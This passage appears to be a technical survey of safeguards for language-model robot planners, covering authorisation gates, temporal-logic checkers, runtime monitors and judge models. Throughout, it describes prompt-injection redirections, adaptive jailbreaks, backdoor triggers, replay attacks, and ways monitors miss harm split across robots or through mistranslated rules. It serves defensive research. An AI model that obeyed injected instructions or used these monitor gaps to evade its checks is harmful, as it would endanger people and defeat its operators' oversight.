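A separate safety gate checks whether the action is physically acceptable. The robot acts only if both gates accept:

Execute = G_authorisation ∧ G_safety

A plan is authorised only if every action in it is. Checking only whether the robot finished its task would be much weaker, because a robot can complete both its own task and the attacker's. This happened in 10 of the 80 single-robot runs in one phase of the kitchen study.

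A valid signature isn't enough, because an attacker could resubmit an old mission. Suppose the robot made an authorised delivery to Station 103 on Monday, and on Tuesday someone submits the same signed mission again. The signature is still valid, but the gate keeps a register of missions and rejects any that are complete, cancelled or expired. It also rejects missions signed for another robot. Protection against reuse depends on the register surviving a crash. If the robot restarts with an old copy, Monday's mission may look unused.

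The gate records every decision in a log. Each entry includes a hash, a short code calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash:

Lᵢ = H(Lᵢ₋₁ ‖ entry i)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two pieces of data. If someone alters Monday's entry, all the later hashes change. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate them, so the system periodically signs the latest hash or stores a copy of it elsewhere. An investigator can then detect changes to entries recorded before that point, but cannot detect an event that the gate never logged.

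*ETA* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for robot agents, in which an interface outside the model checks each command's source, authority and supporting evidence before the robot moves.

### The diverted delivery at the gate

Suppose the nurse signs a mission for robot R1 to carry P1 from the pharmacy to Station 101 through the public corridor before 14:30. At 14:10 the camera captures the notice, and the planner proposes driving to Station 103 instead.

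| Check | Signed mission | Proposed action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Nurse's key | Mission unchanged | Pass |
| Robot | R1 | R1 | Pass |
| Time | Before 14:30 | 14:10 | Pass |
| Action | Pick up, drive, release | Drive | Pass |
| Object | P1 | P1 | Pass |
| Destination | Station 101 | Station 103 | Fail |
| Source of destination | Operator or supervisor | Camera | Fail |
| Safety gate | Not part of the mission | Clear route, normal speed | Pass |

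Two checks fail, so the robot doesn't drive to Station 103. The gate also returns a reason for the rejection, which an intrusion detector could use as an alarm. The alarm would mean that the action was unauthorised, but not that anyone was attacking the robot.

The source check isn't essential here, because Station 103 would fail the destination check whatever its source. It would matter more if the mission allowed either station and a forged sign made the planner choose one over the other. But a language model's output doesn't record which input influenced it. Chepuri and Srivastava's test software assigned the labels. A working robot would need another way to determine why the planner chose Station 103, such as running the planner again without the sign's text.

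### Results with two planners

Chepuri and Srivastava first tried 11 unauthorised actions that they designed to be physically safe. The safety gate alone accepted all 11, as intended, and the two gates together blocked them all. Both setups accepted the seven legitimate actions in the test.

They then tested whether real planners would propose unauthorised actions. Each planner received a mission and an injected message that tried to change the mission in one of six ways, such as substituting another destination or object, or extending the permitted area. In some trials the message followed a fixed template, and in others a second model rewrote it after seeing the planner's last answer. They ran ten trials for each combination of planner, method and type of change.

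| Planner | Attack method | Followed the change | Resulting actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Adaptive | 12 of 60 | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Adaptive | 36 of 60 | 36 of 36 |

The two planners followed the injected change in 109 of 240 trials in total, and the gate blocked all 109 of the resulting unauthorised actions, even though the planners differed greatly. The researchers didn't count a planner's refusal as a success for the gate.

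A perfect score means less here than it would for a detector that learns from examples. The gate compares each action with a list, so an action outside the list should always fail. The test mainly checked that the software translated the planners' answers correctly and that the missions contained the right restrictions. Many of the 109 actions also repeated the same few types. Every attempt to make a planner use a forbidden capability, such as recording video, failed, so only the hand-built actions tested that case.

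There is much less evidence on false alarms. The test included only seven legitimate actions, and a gate that wrongly rejected a third of such actions would still have about a 1 in 17 chance of accepting all seven.

Both planners are small by current standards, and the tests covered only symbolic actions. The researchers haven't yet connected the gate to ROS 2, a simulator or a moving robot, so they haven't shown how it would handle failed grasps and repeated replanning, or how much delay it would add on a working robot.

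### What the gate takes on trust

The researchers prove that the gate accepts only actions that a signed mission permits, assuming that nobody steals the operator's key or tampers with the gate. They also assume that the mission says what the operator meant, which was not always true in their own tests. In one early run, the robot was supposed to return to base only if its battery was low, but the mission left out that condition. An injected message told the robot to return, and the gate accepted the action. The gate rejected the same action after the researchers added the condition.

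The gate also relies on perception. If the positioning system reports that the robot is at Station 101 when it is at Station 103, the gate may let the robot release the package in the wrong place. The gate could also let the robot release the wrong package if that package were falsely labelled P1, because it would check the name and not the contents. Signing the mission doesn't protect against either error.

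Some harmful actions are ones the mission permits. A robot with permission to move a knife to a cutting board might also have permission to move it a few centimetres further, to where someone's hand is. The backdoor in MuTRAP caused a movement like this, and the safety gate might have to stop such a movement. An authorised operator can also sign a harmful mission.

The gate works only if every command passes through it. If the robot's software sends the planner's commands straight to the motors when the gate crashes, an attacker can bypass the gate by crashing it. AuthGuard-R therefore blocks ordinary actions when the gate fails, while a separate policy can still allow emergency actions such as stopping or returning to a marked safe position.

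### Narrow missions and flexible robots

A signed mission may seem to defeat the purpose of using a language model, which is to let people give a loose instruction and leave the details to the model. If the nurse has to specify every object, room and action, an ordinary delivery program might do the job as well. But if the nurse signs a broad mission, such as delivering P1 wherever the ward needs it, the gate would have no basis for rejecting Station 103.

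A mission can specify the result and leave the method to the planner, which can still choose the order of the steps, retry a failed grasp or go around a blocked corridor. The planner can also help write the mission. The nurse would give the order in ordinary words and confirm a short summary. If the nurse knows in advance that either of two corridors or any of several containers would do, the mission can list them all.

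This answer is convincing for deliveries, because the nurse can name the package and the destination. It is weaker for an order such as "tidy the living room", where the owner can't list every object in advance. The mission would have to refer to categories, such as toys on the floor, and the robot would use its cameras to classify objects. An attacker could then use a false label to make the mission cover another object.

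Confirmation also adds work, and a nurse who approves dozens of summaries a day may stop reading them and sign one with the wrong destination. AuthGuard-R can require two people to confirm risky actions and only one to confirm routine ones, which would limit the extra work. Chepuri and Srivastava's experiments didn't include operators, so they don't show how carefully people would check the summaries.

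### When Station 101 really is closed

If the closure notice is genuine, the gate still rejects the trip to Station 103. The robot can't deliver its package, so it has a reason to ask for help. It can tell the nurse that it saw a sign marking Station 101 as closed, without treating the sign as an order. The nurse, or a ward manager with the authority to change deliveries, can check and sign a new version of the mission. Once this replaces the old version, the gate accepts Station 103.

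The request should go through the hospital's own system, not through a phone number on the notice, which an attacker could have supplied. Chepuri and Srivastava's benchmark design pairs each unauthenticated change with the same change in a newly signed mission. A good gate should reject the unauthenticated change and accept the signed one.

Asking takes time, and a medicine may be urgent. If closures are common, the hospital could sign a conditional mission in advance that sends P1 to Station 103 if the ward's authenticated system lists Station 101 as closed, and to Station 101 otherwise. The robot could then respond to a real closure without waiting for anyone, and a forged notice would not change the list.

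Many useful signs only tell a robot what not to do, such as the warnings about wet paint and an out-of-use microwave in Chang and colleagues' tests. A robot could obey these without checking who wrote them, because they only restrict what it does. It would still need authorisation to follow a sign that sends it somewhere new.

That rule would let anyone delay the robot with a false warning. In the kitchen study, the attacker falsely reported that the fridge was leaking and told the robot to put the food in the bin. The robot put no food in the fridge in any of the ten runs, and in nine of them it didn't carry out the attacker's instruction either. A gate would have blocked almost nothing, because the robot mostly failed without attempting a forbidden action. To catch this kind of attack, a detector also has to check whether the robot is making progress.

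## Checking a plan against written rules

An authorised action can still be dangerous, so Chepuri and Srivastava pair their authorisation gate with a separate safety gate. One way to build a safety gate is to write rules that apply no matter who gives the order, such as staying out of private offices, and have software check each plan against them.

### Format and numerical limits

The checks that take the least computation cover the plan's format and the robot's limits. If the delivery robot's top speed is 1.2 metres per second, for example, the checker can reject a plan that sets the speed at 3.

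Dangerous plans often pass checks against written rules. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, gave a simulated household robot nine skills, each with preconditions. To grab an object, for example, the robot had to be near it with empty hands. The simulator rejected any step that broke a precondition or named an unknown skill or object. The researchers then gave an unprotected GPT-4o planner 97 instructions, most of which hid a harmful task among harmless ones. All 97 final plans included the harmful outcome. One plan left an oven running with its door open, which the preconditions didn't prevent because a robot standing beside an oven can both turn it on and open it.

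These checks test only whether each individual step is possible. A rule about which steps are forbidden, or which must come first, has to apply to the whole plan.

### Three rules for the delivery robot

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for such rules. It adds operators for time to ordinary true-or-false logic:

- G p means that p is true at every step.
- F p means that p is true now or at some later step.
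- p U q means that p stays true until q becomes true, and that q does eventually become true.

The symbol ! means "not", and → means "implies".

Suppose the planner proposes this delivery:

1. pick_up(P1)
2. goto(office_2)
3. goto(corridor)
4. goto(station_101)
5. release(P1)

Office 2 is private, and the hospital wants the robot's lid closed before it enters the public corridor. The plan breaks two of these three rules:

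| Rule | In LTL | What the plan does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never enter the private office | G !goto(office_2) | Enters it in step 2 | Fail |
| Stay out of the corridor until the lid is closed | !goto(corridor) U close_lid | Enters in step 3 and never closes the lid | Fail |
| Release the package after picking it up | G(pick_up(P1) → F release(P1)) | Picks it up in step 1 and releases it in step 5 | Pass |

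Replacing step 2 with close_lid fixes both failures. If the planner then changed Station 101 to Station 103, the plan would still pass, because none of the rules mentions the destination. Catching that change would require an authorisation rule.

Software can do the same check by converting each rule into an automaton, a simple machine with a few states. The automaton for the lid rule starts in a waiting state. Closing the lid moves it permanently to "satisfied", and entering the corridor before closing the lid moves it permanently to "violated". The checker feeds the plan to the automaton one step at a time and looks at the final state.

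The third rule is different because no single step can break it. A robot that has picked up P1 may still release it later, so the plan breaks the rule only if it ends before the robot releases P1.

### Safety Chip

Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, applied this method to robots with language-model planners. A designer writes the rules in English, a language model translates them into LTL, and an expert checks the formulas. Safety Chip then checks each action the planner chooses. If an action would break a rule, Safety Chip blocks it and gives the planner an explanation so that it can try another.

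In one example, the robot had to deliver a book, and a rule required it to turn on the coffee machine before picking the book up. Safety Chip blocked the attempt to pick up the book, and the planner added a trip to the coffee machine. Another rule required the robot to take the mail to an office table after shelving the book. When the planner later tried to end the task without doing this, Safety Chip blocked it again, and the planner added the mail delivery.

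The researchers tested 20 simulated household tasks with one to five rules each, in two sets. One set had only rules about the order of visiting rooms, and the other also had rules about objects.

| Planner | Runs that obeyed every rule (rooms / objects) | Tasks completed (rooms / objects) |
|---|---|---|
| Not given the rules | 38% / 30% | 90% / 94% |
| Given the rules in English | 56% / 56% | 100% / 100% |
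| Safety Chip, formulas unchecked | 84% / 94% | 76% / 88% |
| Safety Chip, formulas checked by an expert | 100% / 100% | 98% / 98% |

Mistakes in translation therefore reduced both safety and useful work. As with AuthGuard-R, a perfect safety score is unsurprising, because the monitor had correct rules and the simulator supplied the true state of every object. The planner's poor performance when it had to follow the rules by itself is a more useful result. On a real Spot robot dog with more than five rules, the planner given the rules in English broke at least one in every run.

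### RoboGuard

Safety Chip needs someone to write and check rules about particular objects and rooms. A robot that explores a new building would soon meet places its rules don't mention. RoboGuard, described by Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, automates this work:

1. A designer supplies a few general rules and a description of the robot's functions. The main tests used three rules, which were to respect privacy, not to harm anyone and to avoid hazardous areas.
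2. As the robot explores, its mapping software builds a graph of regions and objects. Links show which regions connect and from where the robot can reach each object.
3. A trusted language model, called the root of trust, reads the general rules, the functions and the graph. It reasons through each rule in turn and writes LTL constraints for that place. If the map contains a construction area, "avoid hazardous areas" might become G !goto(construction_area_1).
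4. Conventional software joins the constraints into one formula, φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ, where ∧ means "and". It converts the formula into an automaton and runs the planner's proposed steps through it.
5. If the plan passes, it goes ahead unchanged. If it fails, the safety formula takes precedence and determines what the robot may do.

The root-of-trust model, which writes the constraints, never receives the user's instruction, so an attacker who jailbreaks the planner can't use the same prompt to manipulate it.

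Ravichandran and colleagues describe the last step as synthesis that follows the planner's proposal as far as the constraints permit, but the published algorithm only returns either the original plan or the safety formula. It has no step that edits individual actions. In a later benchmark, another team sent rejected plans back to the planner for another attempt.

The main tests used a GPT-4o planner for a wheeled Clearpath robot. The researchers chose seven harmful behaviours, including blocking an emergency exit and colliding with a person, and wrote ten prompts for each. They ran all 70 prompts on three simulated maps (a small indoor space, a large indoor space and an outdoor area), adding and removing objects at random, for a total of 210 trials per attack.

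They also tested attackers who adapted to the defence. These attackers ran RoboPAIR, the automated jailbreak method, directly against the guarded robot, with increasing access to its internal state.

| Attack | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared in advance | 92.3% | 2.3% |
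| Adaptive, knows the guardrail's decisions | – | 2.5% |
| Adaptive, also has the map | – | 2.9% |
| Adaptive, has the decisions and constraints | – | 3.8% |
| Adaptive, has all of these | – | 5.2% |

The fall from 92.3% to 2.3% applies to an attacker who doesn't adapt. Giving the attacker full access to the map and constraints roughly doubled the remaining risk. On the real robot, RoboPAIR succeeded on all 35 harmful requests without RoboGuard and on none with it.

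In the office-building tests, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time when the trusted model wrote out its reasoning before writing constraints, and 12.8% of the time when it didn't.

In these tests, the robot completed all ten safe tasks both with and without RoboGuard, so the guardrail did not reduce useful work. But most of the tasks were simple, such as inspecting a plant or counting chairs, and contained little that the guardrail might block.

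Other teams have since found that attacks succeed more often. Taheri and colleagues repeated the test with RoboGuard's 70 harmful behaviours and with 97 instructions of their own. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested RoboGuard on 300 household hazards, such as fires and electric shocks, with five kinds of attack.

| Test | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
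|---|---|---|
| Taheri and colleagues, original behaviours | 98.6% | 5.7% |
| Taheri and colleagues, adaptive attacker | – | 10.0% |
| Taheri and colleagues, their own instructions | 100% | 9.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, household hazards | 47.7% | 23.9% |

Taheri and colleagues were promoting a rival system, but the worst of the four results comes from Wang and colleagues, who were comparing existing guardrails. The original robot could only travel, look and report. A household robot can also heat, pour and switch things on, so its rules can omit a constraint in many more ways.

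RoboGuard also seems to interfere more with useful work in these tests. On Taheri and colleagues' instructions, which usually mixed harmful and harmless tasks, it produced the correct result only 16.5% of the time. A correct result meant completing all the harmless tasks and none of the harmful ones, and RoboGuard has no method for separating them. In the household benchmark, the guardrail's processing took 7.59 seconds per safe task, and the guarded robot took 2.77 times as long overall. That delay may be acceptable before a delivery, but not each time someone steps in front of the robot.

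### Rules that stay active during the task

A plan can pass every check and still go wrong if, say, a child walks in after the robot picks up a hot drink. SafeGate, by Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, therefore attaches a contract to each task it approves. The contract has three kinds of condition:

- Invariants must be true throughout the task. For the hot drink, one might be that the cup stays upright.
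- Guards must be true just before a particular action. The robot might have to confirm that an adult is present before it hands over the cup.
- Abort conditions describe danger and must never become true. One might be that a child is within half a metre.

SafeGate first has a language model look for hazards in the command, the surroundings and what is known about the person. It then matches each hazard to a template from a human-written library, and fixed rules decide the outcome. SafeGate rejects a command with a severe hazard that nothing can prevent. It asks for help if important information is missing or no template fits the hazard. Otherwise, it approves the command and fills in the contract from the templates.

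Before the robot moves, software including a logic solver called Z3 simulates the plan and tests the contract at each step. During the task, a monitor checks guards before each action, invariants after it, and abort conditions both before and after. If any condition fails, the robot halts, and the planner can't override the halt.

In a test on 230 written commands, SafeGate approved 92.8% of the safe ones and none of the 100 unsafe ones. RoboGuard approved 74.7% of the safe commands and 39% of the unsafe ones, but it was designed to check plans, not commands. SafeGate requested help with only 28.3% of the ambiguous commands, whereas GPT-4o, simply prompted to classify them, requested it for 91.3%.

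These figures cover only the decision to approve a command. The researchers tested the contracts on a real robot but reported no failure or false-alarm rates, so there is little evidence about how well the contracts work once the robot is moving.

ROSMonitoring, the ROS 2 monitor that Paltrinieri and Ferrando extended in November 2026, has a clearer demonstration of rules at work during a task. Its rules for the robot with wheels and an arm are all of the "at every step" type. The one about the gripper is:

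G(request to open gripper → !navigation active)

To apply the rule, the monitor has to track whether the robot has accepted a navigation goal and not yet finished it. In one simulation, the robot was carrying a box on a five-metre trip when, after two metres, it received an order to open its gripper. It dropped the box without the monitor, but with the monitor it kept the gripper closed and continued to its destination.

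The monitor sends each event to a separate checking program and waits for a response. In the largest speed test, 400 very short jobs took 0.88 seconds without monitoring and 8.77 seconds with it, or about 20 milliseconds more per job. This delay would hardly affect a robot that drives for a minute per goal, but it might affect one that receives many small commands in quick succession. The checking program approved everything in this test, so complicated rules could add further delay.

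### Limits on motion

LTL is less suitable when safety depends on how fast the robot can stop, as Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge. The rule "never hit a person" is easy to write in LTL, but once the robot has violated it, braking is too late. The last layer of checks therefore uses distances and speeds and runs close to the motors.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, used a language model to help derive a minimum distance from an industrial safety standard:

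d ≥ v_max × T_stop + d_offset

Here d is the distance between the robot and the person, v_max is the highest speed at which they can approach each other, and T_stop is the time the system needs to detect the person and react. The last term is a safety margin of 1.5 times the braking distance. The language model helps only during design, and conventional software applies the formula while the robot runs.

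Suppose the delivery robot approaches a stationary person at 1.2 metres per second. It needs 0.2 seconds to react and can slow down by 1 metre per second every second. Its braking distance is 1.2² ÷ (2 × 1) = 0.72 metres, so the margin is 1.08 metres. It travels another 0.24 metres during the reaction time, so the minimum distance is 1.32 metres. The robot has to stop if the person is any closer.

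A control barrier function makes the limit gradual. It is a function h of the robot's state that is zero or positive when the robot is safe and negative when it isn't. The controller may choose only commands that satisfy:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. h may fall quickly while it is large, but only more and more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it may not fall at all. If the robot starts safe and can always carry out a permitted command, it stays safe.

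For the delivery robot, let h = d − 1.32 and γ = 0.5 per second. Driving at speed v towards a stationary person reduces h by v each second, so the inequality becomes:

v ≤ 0.5(d − 1.32)

At 3.72 metres the robot may drive at its full speed of 1.2 metres per second. At 2.32 metres the limit is 0.5 metres per second, and at 1.32 metres it is zero. If the speed in the planner's output exceeds the limit, the filter lowers it to the limit. Otherwise it changes nothing. Taheri and colleagues describe VLSA, a system that uses such a filter with vision-language-action models. It represents the robot's hand and the obstacle as ellipsoids and corrects a movement only when a collision is imminent.

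Reachability analysis computes all the positions the robot could reach, given the uncertainty in its motion. Suppose the planner tells the robot to drive forward for one second at 1.2 metres per second and then brake at 1 metre per second squared. On average, the robot would stop after 1.92 metres, just short of a person standing 2 metres away. But if its speed could be as high as 1.3 metres per second and its braking as weak as 0.9 metres per second squared, it might travel 2.24 metres. The set of possible positions includes the person's, so the checker rejects the command.

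In their survey of LLM-controlled robots, Huang and colleagues describe a system that estimates these sets from data and uses them to discard a planner's unsafe actions while the robot is running. Another system, SanDRA, does this for driving.

Both methods can give mathematical guarantees, but only about quantities in the model. For example, they can keep a robot from driving into a patient but can't detect that it is delivering the wrong medicine.

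### Missing rules and misidentified objects

A checker can enforce only the rules it has been given. Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec, a guardrail that relied on ready-made rules. It added almost no delay and wrongly stopped only 3.4% of safe tasks, but it failed to intervene in about 80% of attacks.

Having a language model write more checks can make a guardrail stop too many safe tasks. RoboSafe, another guardrail in the benchmark, uses a model to write checks for each action. It missed only 7.2% of attacks but stopped 91% of safe tasks. SafeGate asks for a new template when it finds an unfamiliar hazard, which is more practical but only works if the language model detects the hazard first.

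The rules also depend on the robot's map. In one of RoboGuard's real-world tests, an attacker told the robot to find a person and hit them. The map was empty at first, so no constraints stopped the robot from exploring. When it found someone, RoboGuard added a constraint that kept it away from that person. If the vision software had missed the person or labelled them as a statue, RoboGuard might not have added that constraint. The altered camera images in RoboSpoof, which made a doll look like an apple, could defeat a rule about dolls in the same way.

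Even a correct label may not be enough. Some of RoboGuard's failures involved objects with more than one use, such as a hammer, which can be a tool or a weapon.

### Wrong translations into logic

RoboGuard's designers prove that its second stage always enforces the constraints it receives, but the proof doesn't cover whether those constraints are right. In Taheri and colleagues' tests, every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard got through because the trusted model had written incorrect LTL constraints.

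For the instruction that left the oven on with its door open, the model wrote G !switchoff(oven). This rule forbids turning the oven off, although the danger was leaving it on. In another case, the attacker wanted the robot to unplug a carbon monoxide detector and put it on a closet shelf. The model forbade switching the detector off but not removing it. It also added a constraint that the detector, once grabbed, had to end up on the shelf, which made the attacker's goal a safety requirement.

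Mistakes can be harder to spot than this. RoboGuard's instructions to the trusted model suggest a formula to stop the robot from blocking a place:

G(goto(a) → F !goto(a))

The formula is meant to require a robot that drives to an exit to leave it later. But it refers to the robot's actions, not its position. Suppose a plan has the robot drive to the exit and then report that the task is complete. Reporting is a different action from driving to the exit, so the plan satisfies the formula even though the robot is still parked in the doorway.

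Research on translation from English to LTL has found similar problems. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a translator that produced well-formed formulas 93.7% of the time but captured the intended meaning only 27.8% of the time. The general-purpose models it was compared with did worse, but they date from 2024. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) gives an aerospace example in which GPT-4o treated "unless" as a simple "not". *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports better results overall, but on one requirement the models often reversed the "if" and "then".

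The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites an accuracy of 86% when the user is asked about ambiguous wording and 44% without such questions. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) break the translation into questions with predefined answers. Their translator is at least as accurate as the best language models that can run locally, and it uses as little as a tenth of the time and energy. That makes translation on the robot more practical, but someone still has to confirm that the translation has the intended meaning.

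In Safety Chip, an expert can check the rules because they are fixed before the robot starts. RoboGuard generates new constraints as the map changes, so an expert would have to keep checking them during the task. A hospital could have an expert approve the rules for its permanent rooms and use automatically generated rules only for new objects.

### Harm that no single action reveals

Actions that are each acceptable can cause harm in combination, even when different robots carry them out. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a simulated surveillance mission with three drones and a ground vehicle. The robots' orders forbade them to assemble a complete intelligence profile of a facility without approval. One drone then retrieved a planted note telling the team to divide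 the work.

The language-model planners had one robot record the facility's coordinates and the others collect images, details of its communications and its access routes. Every action had a valid format and was within that robot's own limits, so a monitor on each robot found nothing wrong.

The researchers added monitors for groups of robots and for the whole mission. One mission rule raises an alarm if the team collects all four kinds of information about the facility within a set period without approval. Another adds up the data that all the robots transmit. In one test, the robots had to send 1,200 bytes in total. Each robot could send up to 500 bytes, and the mission limit was 900. Two robots splitting the data evenly would send 600 bytes each and exceed their individual limits. Three or more could stay within those limits, but their total would still set off the mission alarm.

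A mission monitor depends on the reports it receives. If an attacker jams the robot that took the pictures, the monitor may count three kinds of information and wrongly conclude that there is no violation. The system therefore numbers each report to reveal gaps and uses an independent clock to detect when a robot stops reporting. If reports are missing and the rest don't prove a violation, the system's verdict is "unknown".

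The team tested three violations under each of three conditions, with all reports arriving, with one report lost, and with one robot jammed. Monitors on individual robots detected none of them. A central monitor without the missing-report checks detected all three violations when every report arrived, but it wrongly gave the all-clear three times across the two fault conditions. The full system returned "unknown" in those three cases and never wrongly gave the all-clear.

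These results assume that the robots report their own actions accurately, even when their planners have been misled. The rules also have to specify the forbidden combination of tasks and the period in advance. An attacker who spread the four tasks over a longer period would not set off the rule about the facility.

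## Using a second language model as the judge

A judge model is a second language model that rates the first one's plan. It may detect hazards that the written rules leave out, because it already contains a lot of general knowledge about what is dangerous.

### The case for a judge

In *PROTEA*, Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) argue that defences based on logic need carefully defined rules, expert knowledge and a symbolic description of the robot's world. Developers often don't have these, and rules written for one setting seldom carry over to another. A rule against metal in the microwave, for example, doesn't cover paper on a stove, but a language model may recognise both as fire hazards. The team, which includes some of the researchers who built the MuTRAP backdoor, designed PROTEA to catch the kind of plan such an attack produces.

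*Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics* (Khan, Andrev and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to use a second model. A planner's prompt has limited room, so in a long task the record of earlier steps leaves less space for the safety guidelines. The paper's system, SAFER, uses a separate safety model to review each draft plan and send comments to the planner for a revision. Another model, the judge, counts violations of 15 risk criteria in the final plan.

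The researchers tested SAFER on 40 simulated tasks for robot arms, drones and robot dogs. With GPT-4o, it reduced safety violations by 47%, but the plans still averaged about 18 violations per task. The paper also reports a 77.5% reduction with DeepSeek-R1, but the baseline was GPT-4o without SAFER, so that figure combines the effects of the safety review and the change of planner. A language model judge counted the violations, so all of these results depend on its accuracy.

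### How PROTEA checks a plan

PROTEA deals with two difficulties. A home contains hundreds of objects that have nothing to do with the plan, and the harmful steps may be far apart. It works as follows:

1. It removes irrelevant objects from the description of the scene.
2. The judge receives the next action, the list of valid actions, the current scene and the actions so far. It answers "malicious" or "not malicious", with a short reason if the action is malicious.
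3. If the answer is "malicious", the robot stops, and the planner can try again with extra constraints.
4. Otherwise, another call to the model works out how the action changes the scene. PROTEA stores the new scene in an external memory and moves on to the next action.

In the team's main example, a robot is supposed to serve coffee, but an attack has added steps to its plan. The robot puts a medicine container in a box and later throws the box in the bin. Throwing away a box is usually harmless, but here the memory records that the medicine is inside, so the judge has the information it needs to stop the robot. To show that the malicious plan was feasible, the team had a real robot arm carry it out, and the medicine ended up in the bin.

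The memory's accuracy depends on the model that updates it. If that model doesn't record that the medicine is in the box, the last step looks harmless again. In most of the attacks that PROTEA missed, however, the memory was correct but the judge didn't work out the consequences, for example when the robot put a spoon in a bowl and then put the bowl in the microwave.

### Results on HarmPlan

To test PROTEA, the team built a dataset called HarmPlan. They took 750 harmless plans from VirtualHome, a household simulator, and wrote 91 harmful behaviours to insert into them. Fifty of the behaviours are direct and take four to six actions, such as putting paper on a stove and switching it on. The other 41 are indirect and take 6 to 13 actions, such as pouring detergent into a glass and then pouring the glass into a coffee maker. The dataset has three levels of concealment:

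| Level | Behaviour | Position of the harmful steps |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Direct | Together, at the start or end of the plan |
| Medium | Indirect | Two to four harmless steps between them |
| Hard | Indirect | Five or more harmless steps between them |

The researchers ran the altered plans in the simulator to check that a robot could carry them out. The *PROTEA* project page gives a total of 1,438 plans, so if all 750 harmless plans are included, 688 are malicious.

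The team tested six models as judges, using three methods. In the simplest, the judge received the whole plan and the full scene at once. In another, it received the whole plan with a filtered scene. The third was the complete step-by-step version of PROTEA. These are the scores for the simplest and the complete methods:

| Judge | Whole plan: precision | Whole plan: recall | Step by step: precision | Step by step: recall |
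|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 0.929 | 0.955 | 0.689 | 0.946 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.902 | 0.940 | 0.807 | 0.924 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.963 | 0.855 | 0.754 | 0.856 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.924 | 0.787 | – | Higher |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.914 | 0.532 | – | Higher |
| Phi-4 | 0.903 | 0.507 | – | Higher |

The step-by-step method helped the three weakest judges. When given the whole plan and the full scene, these models missed many attacks, especially when the harmful steps were far apart. Filtering the objects raised their recall by up to about 30% on medium and hard plans, and the complete method worked best for them.

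With the three strongest judges, the complete method caught about as many attacks as before but raised many more false alarms. Assuming 750 of the plans are harmless, Grok-3-mini wrongly stopped about 7% of them when it judged whole plans and 39% when it judged step by step. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rate rose from about 3% to 26%. The judges flagged the robot for approaching a bin, turning a light on again or throwing away clean towels.

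Part of the reason is arithmetic. If a judge wrongly flags a share r of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, the share of harmless plans with n steps that it stops is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With r = 2% and ten steps, this is about 18%. The judge also has less information, because the step-by-step prompt leaves out the task's name and description, which the published prompt for whole plans includes. For example, the step-by-step prompt wouldn't show that the owner had asked the robot to clear out old towels.

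The complete method also takes much longer, because it needs two model calls for almost every action. In a sample of 18 plans, it used 22 to 26 calls per plan on average. This took about 25 seconds with GPT-4o-mini and more than three minutes with Grok-3-mini.

Shiqi Zhang, one of the researchers, described PROTEA to Popular Science as "reasonably accurate". That seems fair for the better judges' recall, but those judges did best with the simplest method. All six models are more than a year old, and the trend in the table suggests that today's stronger models would gain little from the step-by-step version.

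### Comparing the command with the instruction

PROTEA's judge checks for harm, so it would probably accept the hospital robot's safe but unauthorised trip to Station 103. The judge has to compare the robot's command with the user's request to catch such a change.

In April 2026, Mingyang Xie and Jin Wei-Kocsis of Purdue University tested a judge of this kind in *From Prompt to Physical Action*. Their robot, which ran on ROS 2, used a language model to convert orders into JSON commands for speed and turning. They assumed the robot's builder had unknowingly installed a compromised add-on for the model. The model was then supposed to make the robot turn left whenever an order contained the phrase "robot car", whatever else the order said.

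The researchers tried two versions of the backdoor. In the first, they trained the model to write the wrong instruction in words when it saw the trigger. When the software then prompted the model for the JSON command, the model usually still produced the right one, so a monitor that checked only the wording would have raised an alarm while the robot behaved correctly. In the second version, they trained the model to write the wrong JSON directly. This attack succeeded about 83% of the time on average across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the models still responded correctly to more than 93% of orders without the trigger. The researchers ran the tests in a simulator and on a small wheeled robot.

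The researchers then added Llama 3 8B as a judge. It received the user's order and the proposed JSON command, and blocked the command if the two didn't match. The attack success rate fell from 83% to about 20%, but the time from order to movement rose from under one second to between 8 and 9 seconds. These times exclude the DeepSeek model, whose speed varied too much. The paper describes false rejections as minimal, because accuracy on ordinary orders stayed about the same, but it gives no separate figure for them.

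The judge still let through about a quarter of the attacks that had worked before, which is a lot for such an easy comparison, since the robot had only a few basic movements and the attack always produced the same left turn. For a robot this simple, the judge could interpret the order and ordinary software could do the comparison. Judges with about 3 billion parameters gave inconsistent verdicts, so model size probably matters.

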